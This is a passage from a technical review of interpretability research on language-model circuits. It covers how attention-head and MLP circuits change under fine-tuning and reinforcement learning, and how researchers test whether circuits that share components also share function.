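Attention components also changed more than MLP components. When the researchers trained a model to lose the ability to continue repeated patterns, the distance was 1.25 for attention and 0.89 for MLPs. When they trained it to forget biological facts, the distances were 0.84 and 0.57. Results from a study that compares only attention heads may therefore not apply to MLP blocks, which tend to change less.

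Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning can identify different parts of the model than tracing the circuit twice, though it is much easier. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, then used edge attribution patching to find which components mattered to the task. The layers that changed most were generally not those with the most important components. How much a head's attention changes is therefore poor evidence of whether a circuit has survived fine-tuning.

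### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns from a reward. Because this reinforces answers the model can already produce, it might leave more of the circuit intact than supervised fine-tuning does.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 attention heads, with reinforcement learning on the science questions they had used for supervised fine-tuning. They used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

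| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | 265 | 296 |
| Share of all heads | 51.6% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Base circuit's heads kept | | 52% | 68% |
| Share kept by a random circuit of the same size | | 46% | 51% |

A random circuit that covers a given share of the model's heads contains, on average, the same share of the base circuit's heads, so the last row matches the shares of all heads. The observed figures are about 6 and 17 percentage points above chance.

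Under the hypergeometric distribution, the overlap exceeds chance by about three standard deviations for supervised fine-tuning and eight for reinforcement learning, so random selection is unlikely to explain either. But neither model comes close to fully preserving the base circuit. A circuit of 265 heads could contain at most 89% of the base circuit, and the overlap covers only about a seventh of the distance from chance to that limit for the supervised model and about a third for the reinforcement learning model.

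Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, not the base model, which complicates the comparison. About 154 of the base heads were in the supervised circuit, and about 202 were in the circuit after reinforcement learning. On the simplest reading, reinforcement learning restored heads that supervised training had removed. Alternatively, the search may select some different heads each time it runs, which is plausible when a circuit contains half the model's heads.

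Models may also keep more of a circuit because they have learned less. Rojas Nunez and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping models by their score on the new task. The two methods preserved similar amounts at low scores, but at the highest scores reinforcement learning kept 15.8 points more of the base circuit. Reinforcement learning also led to less forgetting on other benchmarks. These two results are only indirectly linked, because the circuits were for answering chemistry questions, while the benchmarks tested abilities such as common-sense reasoning and following instructions.

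All these results come from one model. *PolyFact* (2026) found that GRPO reorganised heads more than supervised fine-tuning did in another model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In the base model, up to half of the heads most important for processing particular languages were in the first layer. That peak share fell to about 40% after supervised fine-tuning and about 20% after GRPO, which spread these heads over the first eleven layers. This is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning generally preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning does, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the importance scores are correlational and the task is different.

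### New heads after reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared Qwen2.5-Math models with versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning, using output from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. After this training, the circuit kept about two-thirds of its original heads and all of its MLP blocks, but it also gained many other heads.

Park and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model themselves and traced a circuit every 100 steps. Under supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated, and only a few new ones remained at the end. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes. But when they repeated GRPO on a Llama model that was weaker at mathematics, many more heads joined the circuit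 in later training. A model's initial skill may affect the outcome as much as the training method.

The researchers tested how important the new heads were by setting the outputs of 5 to 10 of them to zero. The table gives accuracy on AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. "Base-only heads" are in the base model's circuit but not in the trained model's. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz.

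| Model | Heads ablated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base-only heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base-only heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
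| 7B | TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

These results only weakly support the claim that the new heads are responsible for the new skill. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem. In the larger model, removing the new heads improved three of the four scores. On GPQA and AMC, the smaller model also lost more from removing the base-only heads than from removing the new ones, but the base-only heads should no longer matter if training had replaced them.

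A separate, stronger result comes from the model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. Ablating about ten of its new heads reduced scores sharply, often to nearly zero. But removing the TriviaQA heads had the same effect in the distilled model of the same size, so the damage may not be specific to reasoning. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers would help settle this.

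The researchers count a head as new if it enters the circuit after training, so the "new" heads, like the extra heads in Goat's circuit, may already have had some effect before training. When the researchers increased the outputs of some of these heads by 30% in the base model, its score rose on one mathematics benchmark and fell on others. The prompts also differed between the two models. Each model's normal text was in its own style of answer, and its altered text was in the other model's style. Some of the difference between the circuits could therefore come from the text.

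Park and colleagues contrast their findings with the preserved entity-tracking circuit and suggest that the outcome depends on the task and the type of training. That seems right, but the two results are also more similar than they look, because in both cases most of the old heads remained in the circuit and the search after training found many additional ones.

### The amount of training

Longer training doesn't always mean steadily greater change to the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that fewer nodes and edges changed between successive checkpoints as accuracy improved. In the highest-scoring runs of Rojas Nunez and colleagues, the supervised model kept 63.5% of the base circuit after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two. With reinforcement learning, the share kept rose from 69.8% to 72.5%.

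A circuit can also keep changing after the model's behaviour has stabilised. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traced subject-verb agreement through the pretraining of several Pythia models. In the one-billion-parameter model, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried almost all the information about grammatical number at first. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, though the behaviour had often stabilised well before the heads changed. Pretraining is much longer than most fine-tuning, so these results don't show how quickly a circuit would change during fine-tuning, but they do show that a new search is needed to check whether the circuit has changed, even when accuracy hasn't.

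### Training only the components that help

If fine-tuning often strengthens components that already exist, researchers could try to train only those. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, did this for mathematical word problems. (Prakash also led the entity-tracking study.) Their method has three steps:

1. Generate a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and find the token that sends the model wrong. The researchers feed in the incorrect solution one token at a time and let the model finish it. The pivotal token is the first one after which the model no longer reaches the right answer.
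2. Use desiderata-based component masking to find which attention components and MLP neurons favour the better token at that point. Here the mask doubles the outputs of selected components instead of patching them, and training rewards a larger gap between the two tokens' logits.
3. Update only the selected components, with at most 50 training steps.

In one example, a partial solution reads "6 girls were absent, but". Continuing it with "no" leads to a wrong answer, while "the" leads to the right one.

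The table compares this method's accuracy with that of two alternatives. One trains on the same pivotal tokens but can update any component. The other uses LoRA on ordinary training problems.

| Model | Before | Selected components only | Any component | LoRA | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 | 1.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 0.17% |
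| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 0.25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 0.44% |

Changing only 1.59% of the components in Gemma-2-2B produced the largest gain, 11.4 points. But updating any component worked about as well in all four models, and LoRA did better in two of them. Most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the pivotal tokens rather than from restricting the update to a circuit.

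Restricting the update might protect other abilities, but the evidence is mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, LoRA lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2 points. The restricted update left the score almost unchanged, but the unrestricted update on the same tokens didn't lower it either. In Gemma-2-9B, with a cruder way of choosing the tokens, restriction reduced the drop in the general-knowledge score from 4.0 points to 0.4.

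Chen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to locating a circuit and then training it. On arithmetic, updating 800 components from the circuit did no better than updating 800 random ones, though both did better than updating everything. Using the circuit found after a full round of fine-tuning gave a clear advantage. A circuit found before training can therefore be a poor guide to which components the model will need. Constructive Circuit Amplification trains for 50 steps, which may give the circuit less time to change, but a random selection of the same size would still be a useful control.

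### Training a model to have a smaller circuit

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, changes the circuit on purpose while trying to keep the behaviour the same. The aim is a circuit small enough to check thoroughly. The method repeats four steps:

1. Rank the circuit's remaining edges by their estimated causal effect.
2. Remove the weakest 30%, replacing what they carry with activations from an altered prompt.
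3. Train a LoRA adapter so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the result if accuracy falls by no more than 5 points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, restore the previous version and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours, including IOI and subject-verb agreement, in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without changing the weights gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so retraining accounts for most of the reduction. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning also shrank the circuits, to about half their original size.

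The condensed circuits are mostly subsets of the circuits in the original model. In the median case, a circuit found in the original model by the usual method contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, while a random set of the same size would contain 8%. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, condensation left 24 heads, and 17 of them are in the published circuit, including all three mover heads. The matching search in the original model returned 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 in the published circuit.

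Removing the condensed IOI circuits from the retrained models reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, about chance for a choice between two names. Removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. The retrained models therefore depend on the smaller circuits, and the change is more than a simpler description of the old computation.

Two versions of a model can therefore give nearly the same answers while depending on circuits of very different sizes. A low Jaccard index between those circuits could mean only that training removed redundant paths, which is a reason to report the overlap coefficient as well when assessing preservation. Condensation also raised perplexity on a separate set of texts by 9% in the median case, and it did poorly on some tasks. For completing Python documentation in Qwen3-0.6B, the condensed circuit had 1,877 edges, compared with 798 for the ordinary one.

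### A procedure for checking preservation

1. Measure accuracy on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. If the base model is close to chance, ask what the model has learned, because there may be no working circuit to preserve.
2. Search both models with the same prompts, altered prompts, ablation method and cut-off. Count heads, MLP blocks and edges separately.
3. Calculate the overlap expected by chance from the circuit sizes. Then repeat the search on the base model with different examples, to see how much overlap is possible when nothing has changed.
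4. Run the base model's circuit, and random circuits of the same size, in the fine-tuned model. Report faithfulness and the share of any improvement reproduced.
5. Ablate the old circuit in the full fine-tuned model, and separately ablate the components that joined after training. Test the added components in the base model too, in case the first search missed them.
6. Repeat the comparison at several checkpoints. When comparing training methods, start them from the same model and compare versions with similar accuracy on the new task.

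## Telling shared heads from shared function

Counting the components that two circuits share doesn't show what those components do in each circuit. This is true whether the circuits come from two tasks or from one model before and after fine-tuning. The table lists the four possible outcomes and the results that would point to each.

| Heads | Function | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The heads overlap, and a signal taken from them in one task works in the other |
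| Same | Different | The heads overlap, but their signals from one task don't work in the other |
| Different | Same | The heads barely overlap, but each set can stand in for the other |
| Different | Different | The heads barely overlap, and exchanging the sets works no better than using random heads |

"Function" here means the step a head performs, stated as a rule that connects what it reads to what it writes. The outcome can differ from one step of a circuit to the next, so researchers should test each group of heads separately. They have four main tests:

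- Compare what a head attends to and what it writes in each task.
- Exchange heads or their activations between the two tasks.
- Exchange only a learned subspace of the activations.
- Find an intervention that changes the behaviour in one task, then apply it to the other.

Comparing heads' attention and output is the easiest test, but it only suggests what the heads do, as it did for the mover heads in GPT-2 XL.

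### Exchanging parts of two circuits

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, developed an exchange test for models that process both text and images. They tested three models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on five tasks. Each task had a text form and an image form, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. For each form, they found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. Each circuit consisted of attention heads and individual MLP neurons at particular token positions. The text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average.

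The researchers divided each circuit into a data part (the list or picture), a question part and an answer part (the last token). To exchange the question parts, they proceeded as follows:

1. Remove the question part from the text circuit and put in the image circuit's question part at the matching positions.
2. Run this mixed circuit on the text task with everything else ablated, and measure its faithfulness.
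3. Do the reverse on the image task, and average the two results.
4. Repeat the exchange with the same number of random components.

If *F* is faithfulness, the score is

(*F* exchanged − *F* random) / (*F* original − *F* random)

A score of 1 means that the exchange does not reduce performance, and 0 means that the exchanged components work no better than random ones. The question and answer parts scored high, even though their overlap, corrected for chance, was only 12% and 38%. The data parts had almost no overlap and scored about zero.

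The data result is fairly good evidence that the components have different functions. An image patch has no matching word, so the researchers let the exchanged components act at every data position. This should have made the test easier to pass, but the exchange failed.

The high scores for the question and answer parts need more careful interpretation because this test changes which components stay active, but not the prompt. When the image circuit's question part works on a text prompt, its components must already respond usefully to text. The model therefore has more suitable components than the search on text selected, so the low overlap may partly reflect a choice among redundant components.

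Nikankin and colleagues also found that activations for images come to resemble those for the matching text only in later layers. When they copied the later activations back into earlier layers and reran the model, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between images and text. They tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, so the figure is probably optimistic. Still, the result suggests that part of the gap arises because image activations come to resemble text activations so late in the model.

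### Describing a box and adding to it

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* uses an exchange test to compare two operations in entity tracking. The prompts describe the contents of seven boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), change them ("Put the watch into Box 1") and end with "Box 1 contains the". Both "peach" and "watch" are correct completions. In CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model with extra training on code, the researchers traced one circuit for the described object and another for the added one.

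Both circuits have the same four groups of heads as the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B.

| Group | Heads for the described object | Heads for the added object | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 10 | 21 | Very low |
| Position detectors | 25 | 40 | Very low |
| Position transmitters | 26 | 20 | Clear |
| Value fetchers | 45 | 37 | Highest |

The researchers replaced a group of heads in one circuit with the matching group from the other. They then mean-ablated all heads outside this mixed circuit and measured how often the object in question was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Exchanging the structure readers gave the highest score, although the two circuits share very few of these heads. They act at the box number in the description in one circuit and in the "Put" phrase in the other. The researchers conclude that both sets bind an object to its box.

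An overlap count alone would have suggested that the two operations bind objects in unrelated ways. But a high exchange score can also arise when a circuit depends little on the exchanged group, and the circuit for the described object has only ten structure readers. Comparing the result with that of exchanging a random group of the same size, as Nikankin and colleagues did, would rule this out.

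The pattern was similar in Gemma-2-2B. The structure readers and the position detectors both overlapped little. The structure readers still worked well when exchanged, but the position detectors worked badly and seemed to favour either the described object or the added one. Components with low overlap can therefore have the same function or different ones, even in neighbouring steps of one circuit.

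A model can use similar circuits and still combine their results poorly. CodeLlama's first word was correct in 91% of cases, but its complete answer was correct in only about 19%. It usually named either the described objects or the added ones, but rarely both.

### Exchanging a learned subspace

Two sets of heads could perform similar steps but encode their results differently. To check for this, the researchers exchanged part of the activation at the last token. In their example, the question in the original prompt is about a box that holds an apple and a photo. The second object described is the jade, and the object in the first "Put" phrase is the map, but both are in other boxes. In the altered prompt, the question is about a box that holds both the second object described (an orange) and the object in the first "Put" phrase (a pear).

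If the activation carries positions, patching it from the altered prompt into the original should make the model answer "jade" or "map". Neither is correct in the original prompt, and neither occurs in the altered one. The full test had these steps:

1. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in 500 last-token activations from prompts without any changes to the boxes.
2. Train a mask to select a small number of these directions, so that patching them alone produces the described object, "jade".
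3. Test whether the same directions also produce the added object, "map".
4. Train another mask for the added object and test it on the described one.

Each set of directions worked about as well for the other object as for its own. The two sets also overlapped heavily in layers 15 to 25, where the model uses information about position. A similar test in later layers, where the activation carries the object itself, gave the same result. The two circuits therefore appear to pass both position and content through equivalent subspaces.

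These patches affect only the last token, where the position transmitters and value fetchers act. The evidence for a common code is therefore limited to these two groups, whose heads overlap most. It doesn't show whether the structure readers, which act earlier in the text, write in the same code.

A mask that selects too many directions would work for both objects even if the model encoded them differently, so the size of the mask matters. Training the mask can also find directions that change the answer when patched but have little effect in ordinary runs.

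### A different route for removal

CodeLlama handles removing an object from a box differently from adding one. Including a phrase such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" in the prompt lowered the removed object's rank relative to the other objects, even when the question was about a different box.

They then trained probes to detect whether a given object was in a given box, had left it or had never been there. The probes worked at both the object's token and the box number. Erasing the information at the box number didn't change the answer, but erasing it at the object's token brought the removed object back into the answer. The model apparently puts a suppression tag on the object that isn't tied to a particular box.

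Accuracy on the dataset can't reveal this. Each object is in only one box, so suppressing an object everywhere gives the right answer. The researchers therefore wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations in which a global tag should cause an error. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
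| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of them. What is in the other box? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box. What is in that box? | 62% | 1% |

Unlike the pill example, the hat example is ambiguous, since a reader might assume that the hat had moved to Box 0 before it was removed. Erasing the tag also restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's errors with the hat and 73% of those with the pill, which supports the researchers' explanation.

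For the peach, erasing the tag corrected only 24% of the errors, probably because the model must also work out which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this error, so it must have some way of overriding the tag. The researchers did not find a specific circuit for removal. Removing an object is clearly a different function from adding one, but how many heads the two operations share is unknown.

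### One head with different outputs

A head can also belong to the circuits of several tasks and write something different in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies such heads by converting their outputs directly into scores for words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 16.25 writes words such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Head 13.22 writes "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals. The paper calls these lexical task heads because the words describe the task.

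One study compared two ways of posing the same task. Instruction prompts describe the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", while example prompts demonstrate it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". A head counted as a lexical task head for a prompt style if at least one of its ten highest-scoring words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. Across 17 tasks, the two styles shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones.

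Yang and colleagues then averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one style, scaled them up, and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify the task. Outputs from instruction prompts and from example prompts improved accuracy by similar amounts. As a control, they inserted outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. These had much less effect, even though the two tasks share some of the heads.

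The control makes this a good test of whether the signal is the same. The signal the heads pass on is interchangeable between two styles of one task, but differs for a different task. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task, so other components must account for most of the performance in some tasks.

But different outputs don't always mean different functions. A mover head writes "Matthew" for one sentence and "Robert" for another, but in both cases it copies the name it attends to. Head 16.25 may likewise follow a single rule, such as writing the kind of answer the prompt requires. Whether its function is the same for capitals and companies depends on how broadly we describe that function. Researchers could test the broad description by using it to predict what the head writes in a task they haven't yet examined.

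Exchanging activations also can't show where a signal originates. Like the heads that Sun and colleagues studied, the lexical task heads could be passing on something the model computed in earlier layers.

The same heads can also perform the same function more or less strongly, so a behaviour can become unreliable even when its circuit keeps the same heads and functions. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. Scaling up the heads' outputs corrected some of the failures.

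### Different circuits for one copying task

Overlap can be low even when the task hasn't changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a task that requires only copying. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the same five words again. The model must repeat the target.

The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed set, drew three samples for each, searched for a circuit in every sample, and found 75 circuits. Their method, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), tests each connection by removing it, and keeps those whose removal changes the model's output by more than a set amount.

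Most of the difference that made circuits for different word-frequency bands look specialised would have appeared without any change in word frequency. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, and circuits from different samples of the same band reached 0.385.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections found only for one band and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

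transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the same band

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and 73 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. Adding random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The supposedly specialised connections therefore help with copying in general.

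The circuits found in the five conditions share more than the connections common to all five. Those connections recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model, but connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring a connection to appear in every search can make one mechanism look like several, because the search may pick a different redundant path each time.

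Failing to find a difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two known routes. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall. In these models, circuits for the same route transferred almost perfectly, while connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other (transfer efficiency of −6%). This control shows that the method can detect a large difference in function, but it is weaker evidence that the method can detect subtle ones.

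The researchers also patched the activation at the last token from one band to another. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the patched prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But these results are from the layer where patching worked best, which was the final layer in two of the models. At the final layer, the activation may already contain the answer, so the patch could succeed even if the models had computed that answer in different ways. The transfer of connections is better evidence of a common mechanism.

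They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy in the largest model by 85 points. In exchange tests that keep whole heads, an exchanged head may therefore succeed through connections that belong to neither circuit, so exchanging individual connections is a stricter test.

### Carrying an intervention from one task to another

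The repair experiment on Colored Objects used knowledge of a connection in one task to intervene in another. A simpler version takes a set of heads from one task and ablates it in another. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) uses this approach to study contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, adding "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." before "The capital of China is" makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo".

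They studied 19 kinds of relation in Llama-3.1-8B, including capitals, colours and parts of objects. For each one, they searched for the 80 heads whose ablation best countered the distraction. If *M* is the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one, the recovery is

(*M* after ablation − *M* distracted) / (*M* undistracted − *M* distracted)

The head sets worked best on their own relation, next best on related ones, and least well on unrelated ones. A set found by searching a mixture of relations had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly above the 1.40 for sets tailored to each relation. It also interfered less with prompts that contained no distraction.

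The mixed set shared an average of about 33 of its 80 heads with each separate set, compared with 6 expected by chance. This is better evidence of shared heads than the fact that 75 of the 80 appeared in at least one separate set, because 19 random sets of 80 would be expected to include about 63 of them. Heads that appeared in many of the separate sets also accounted for most of the effect, with a recovery of 1.35, compared with 0.08 for heads that appeared in few.

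These results support a shared set of heads with some variation between relations, but, as Zheng and Shi acknowledge, they don't establish what the heads do. A recovery above 1 means that ablating the heads favours the right answer more than removing the distraction would, so the heads must affect more than the distraction. All the prompts also repeat a sentence pattern and require a single word, so a general copying mechanism could explain the transfer without any common way of handling relations.

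### Shared answers without shared reasoning

The same intervention may affect two tasks only because both express their answers in the same way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* illustrates this problem in Pythia-410M. The researchers selected eight heads using prompts in which the balance between two symbols affects the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then ablated these heads in a language task in which the model reads 16 reports and judges whether more of them support one state, such as a door being open, than its opposite.

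Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for the symbol heads, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the language task itself. The symbol heads matter to the language task, though they may only produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence.

Changing the answer words helps separate these explanations. The researchers selected heads for the symbol task with "various" and "successful" as the possible answers, then tested them with other pairs. Ablating these heads removed 77% of the effect of the symbol counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Ablating heads selected for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%. At least part of what the original heads do therefore depends on the answer words.

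Researchers comparing two tasks should use a different answer format in each, and include a control task that has the same format as one of them but requires different reasoning. If ablating the shared heads damages both main tasks but not the control, a common answer format is unlikely to explain why both tasks use those heads. The specificity gap can provide this check only if one of its comparison tasks has the same kind of answer.

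## Choosing a definition of a circuit when components are shared

Different heads can perform the same function and the same heads can perform different ones, so whether two tasks use "the same circuit" depends on what we mean by a circuit. Researchers work with at least five definitions, and each implies its own rule for when two circuits count as one. Three earlier results make good test cases:

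- IOI and Colored Objects share 25 of 32 heads in GPT-2 Medium.
- In GPT-2 XL, some heads have similar roles in both tasks, but the two lists of the ten most important heads are disjoint.
- Goat's 175-head circuit for entity tracking contains 54 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit.

| A circuit is | Two circuits are the same if | 25 of 32 heads | GPT-2 XL | 72 and 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
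| A set of components | They have the same members | Two, or one if 78% is enough | Two | Two |
| A subgraph | They have the same connections at matching positions | Two | Two | Two |
| A set of neurons or features | They have the same members | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| A causal model aligned with the network | The same causal model fits both | Depends on the level of detail | One, if the roles are confirmed | One |
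| A soft set | Their weights are similar enough | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |

### Sets of components

If a circuit is a set of heads and MLP blocks, two circuits are strictly the same only if every member matches. All three cases then involve two circuits, but so would two searches on one task whose results differed by a single head. Researchers therefore usually count two circuits as the same if they overlap heavily. With a cut-off of 75%, IOI and Colored Objects have one circuit, even though the heads that steer the mover heads differ between the tasks. The count can also depend on how overlap is measured, since Llama-7B and Goat have one circuit by the overlap coefficient (0.75) and two by the Jaccard index (0.28).

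Large overlap also differs from identity because it isn't transitive. Suppose circuit X contains heads 1 to 10, Y contains heads 2 to 11, and Z contains heads 3 to 12. The Jaccard index is 0.82 for X and Y, 0.82 for Y and Z, and 0.67 for X and Z. With a cut-off of 0.75, X would count as the same circuit as Y, and Y as the same circuit as Z, but X would not count as the same circuit as Z.

### Subgraphs

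*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit as a minimal set of connections that preserves a behaviour when all other connections are ablated. This definition separates IOI from Colored Objects, because the heads that detect repetition pass their information to inhibition heads in IOI and to content gatherer heads in Colored Objects. Many studies also specify the token position where each component acts. To compare positions across tasks, a researcher must first decide which tokens correspond, for example whether the second "Robert" in IOI corresponds to the second "pencil" in Colored Objects.

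The drawback is that each search can return a different circuit for the same task. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, only 1–2% of the connections found for a single word-frequency band appeared in all three searches on that band, compared with 57–82% of the connections common to every band. They suggest that each search samples from a class of equally valid subgraphs. Their method also decided whether to include each connection once for all token positions, and deciding separately for each position could produce even more variation.

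### Neurons and learned features

Whole heads may be too coarse a unit for defining a circuit. Li and Subramani point out that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks can share a head while relying on different features inside it.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a small network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its two middle neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, so each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the coordinates back gives two variables that each hold one input, and an experimenter can then change one without affecting the other. The two inputs therefore share components if the circuit is defined as a list of neurons, but not if it is defined as a list of features.

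The studies compared whole heads, so none of the three test cases can be answered under this definition until someone traces the circuits again with finer units. Neuron circuits also vary so much between examples of one task that the task would seem to have many circuits. With learned features, the result depends on which features the separate training run produced, and comparing two models requires a way to match their features.

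### Causal models

Causal abstraction defines a circuit by what it computes. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. To test whether a simple causal model *H* describes a network *N*, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Assign each variable in *H* its own group of units in *N*, without overlap. Units that match no variable can stay unassigned.
2. Define how the activations of each group translate into a value of its variable.
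3. Intervene on a group in *N*, run the network, and translate the result.
4. Make the matching intervention on *H*, run it, and compare.

If *i* is an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) the matching intervention on the causal model, and τ the translation of states, *H* is an abstraction of *N* when

τ(run(*N* with *i*)) = run(*H* with ω(*i*))

for every intervention that has a match. The position test for entity tracking fits this scheme: *H* computes the queried box's place in the list and then looks up the object there, and patching the position transmitters sets the first of these variables. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such patches for which the network gives the predicted answer.

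Under this definition, two circuits are the same if the same causal model fits both, wherever their components are. Llama-7B and Goat therefore have the same circuit, at least for the steps that researchers tested. The two tasks in GPT-2 XL would also have the same circuit if interventions confirmed the roles of the heads.

Under this definition, whether IOI and Colored Objects share a circuit depends on how detailed the description is. "Find the repetition, select a candidate, copy it" fits both tasks, but a model in which selection works by suppressing the repeated word fits only IOI. At the extreme, a causal model with just an input and an output fits every network with the same behaviour, so they would all count as having the same circuit. Anyone using this definition therefore has to fix the level of detail before comparing circuits.

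### Soft sets

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives every connection *e* a weight instead of deciding whether it belongs:

*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(full model)]

Here *L* measures performance on the task. Two of these soft circuits are equivalent if the rank correlation between their weights is at least α.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks defined by how many digits each of the two numbers has. The number of circuits depended on α. All 64 subtasks belonged to one family at α = 0.4 and to about five families at 0.6, and each had its own circuit as α approached 1. The families may still reflect real differences. For example, problems with the longer number first and those with the shorter number first fell into different families, and the model tended to be more accurate when the longer number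 came first, in some cases by more than 20%.

This definition suits the comparison of Llama-7B with Goat, where the circuit sizes depended partly on how many heads the researchers started with. It also suits GPT-2 XL, because a head that narrowly misses one of the top-ten lists still counts. But rank correlation counts the order of negligible connections as much as the order of essential ones, and Gemma-2-2B has over 79,000 connections. Ablating connections one at a time also gives a low weight to any that have a backup.

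Sun's weights are averages over a task, whereas Li and Subramani suggest a "soft" or "fuzzy" circuit whose membership varies with the input. This might help because circuits differ between examples of the same task. In their component circuits found with EAP-IG, components that appear in at least 85% of a task's examples make up an average of 61% of a single example's circuit, and those that appear in every example make up only 38%. A fixed list has to either leave out the less common components or include some that many examples don't use. However, comparing two tasks with soft circuits would also require a rule for matching the inputs of one task to those of the other.

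### Why a list of components does not define a mechanism

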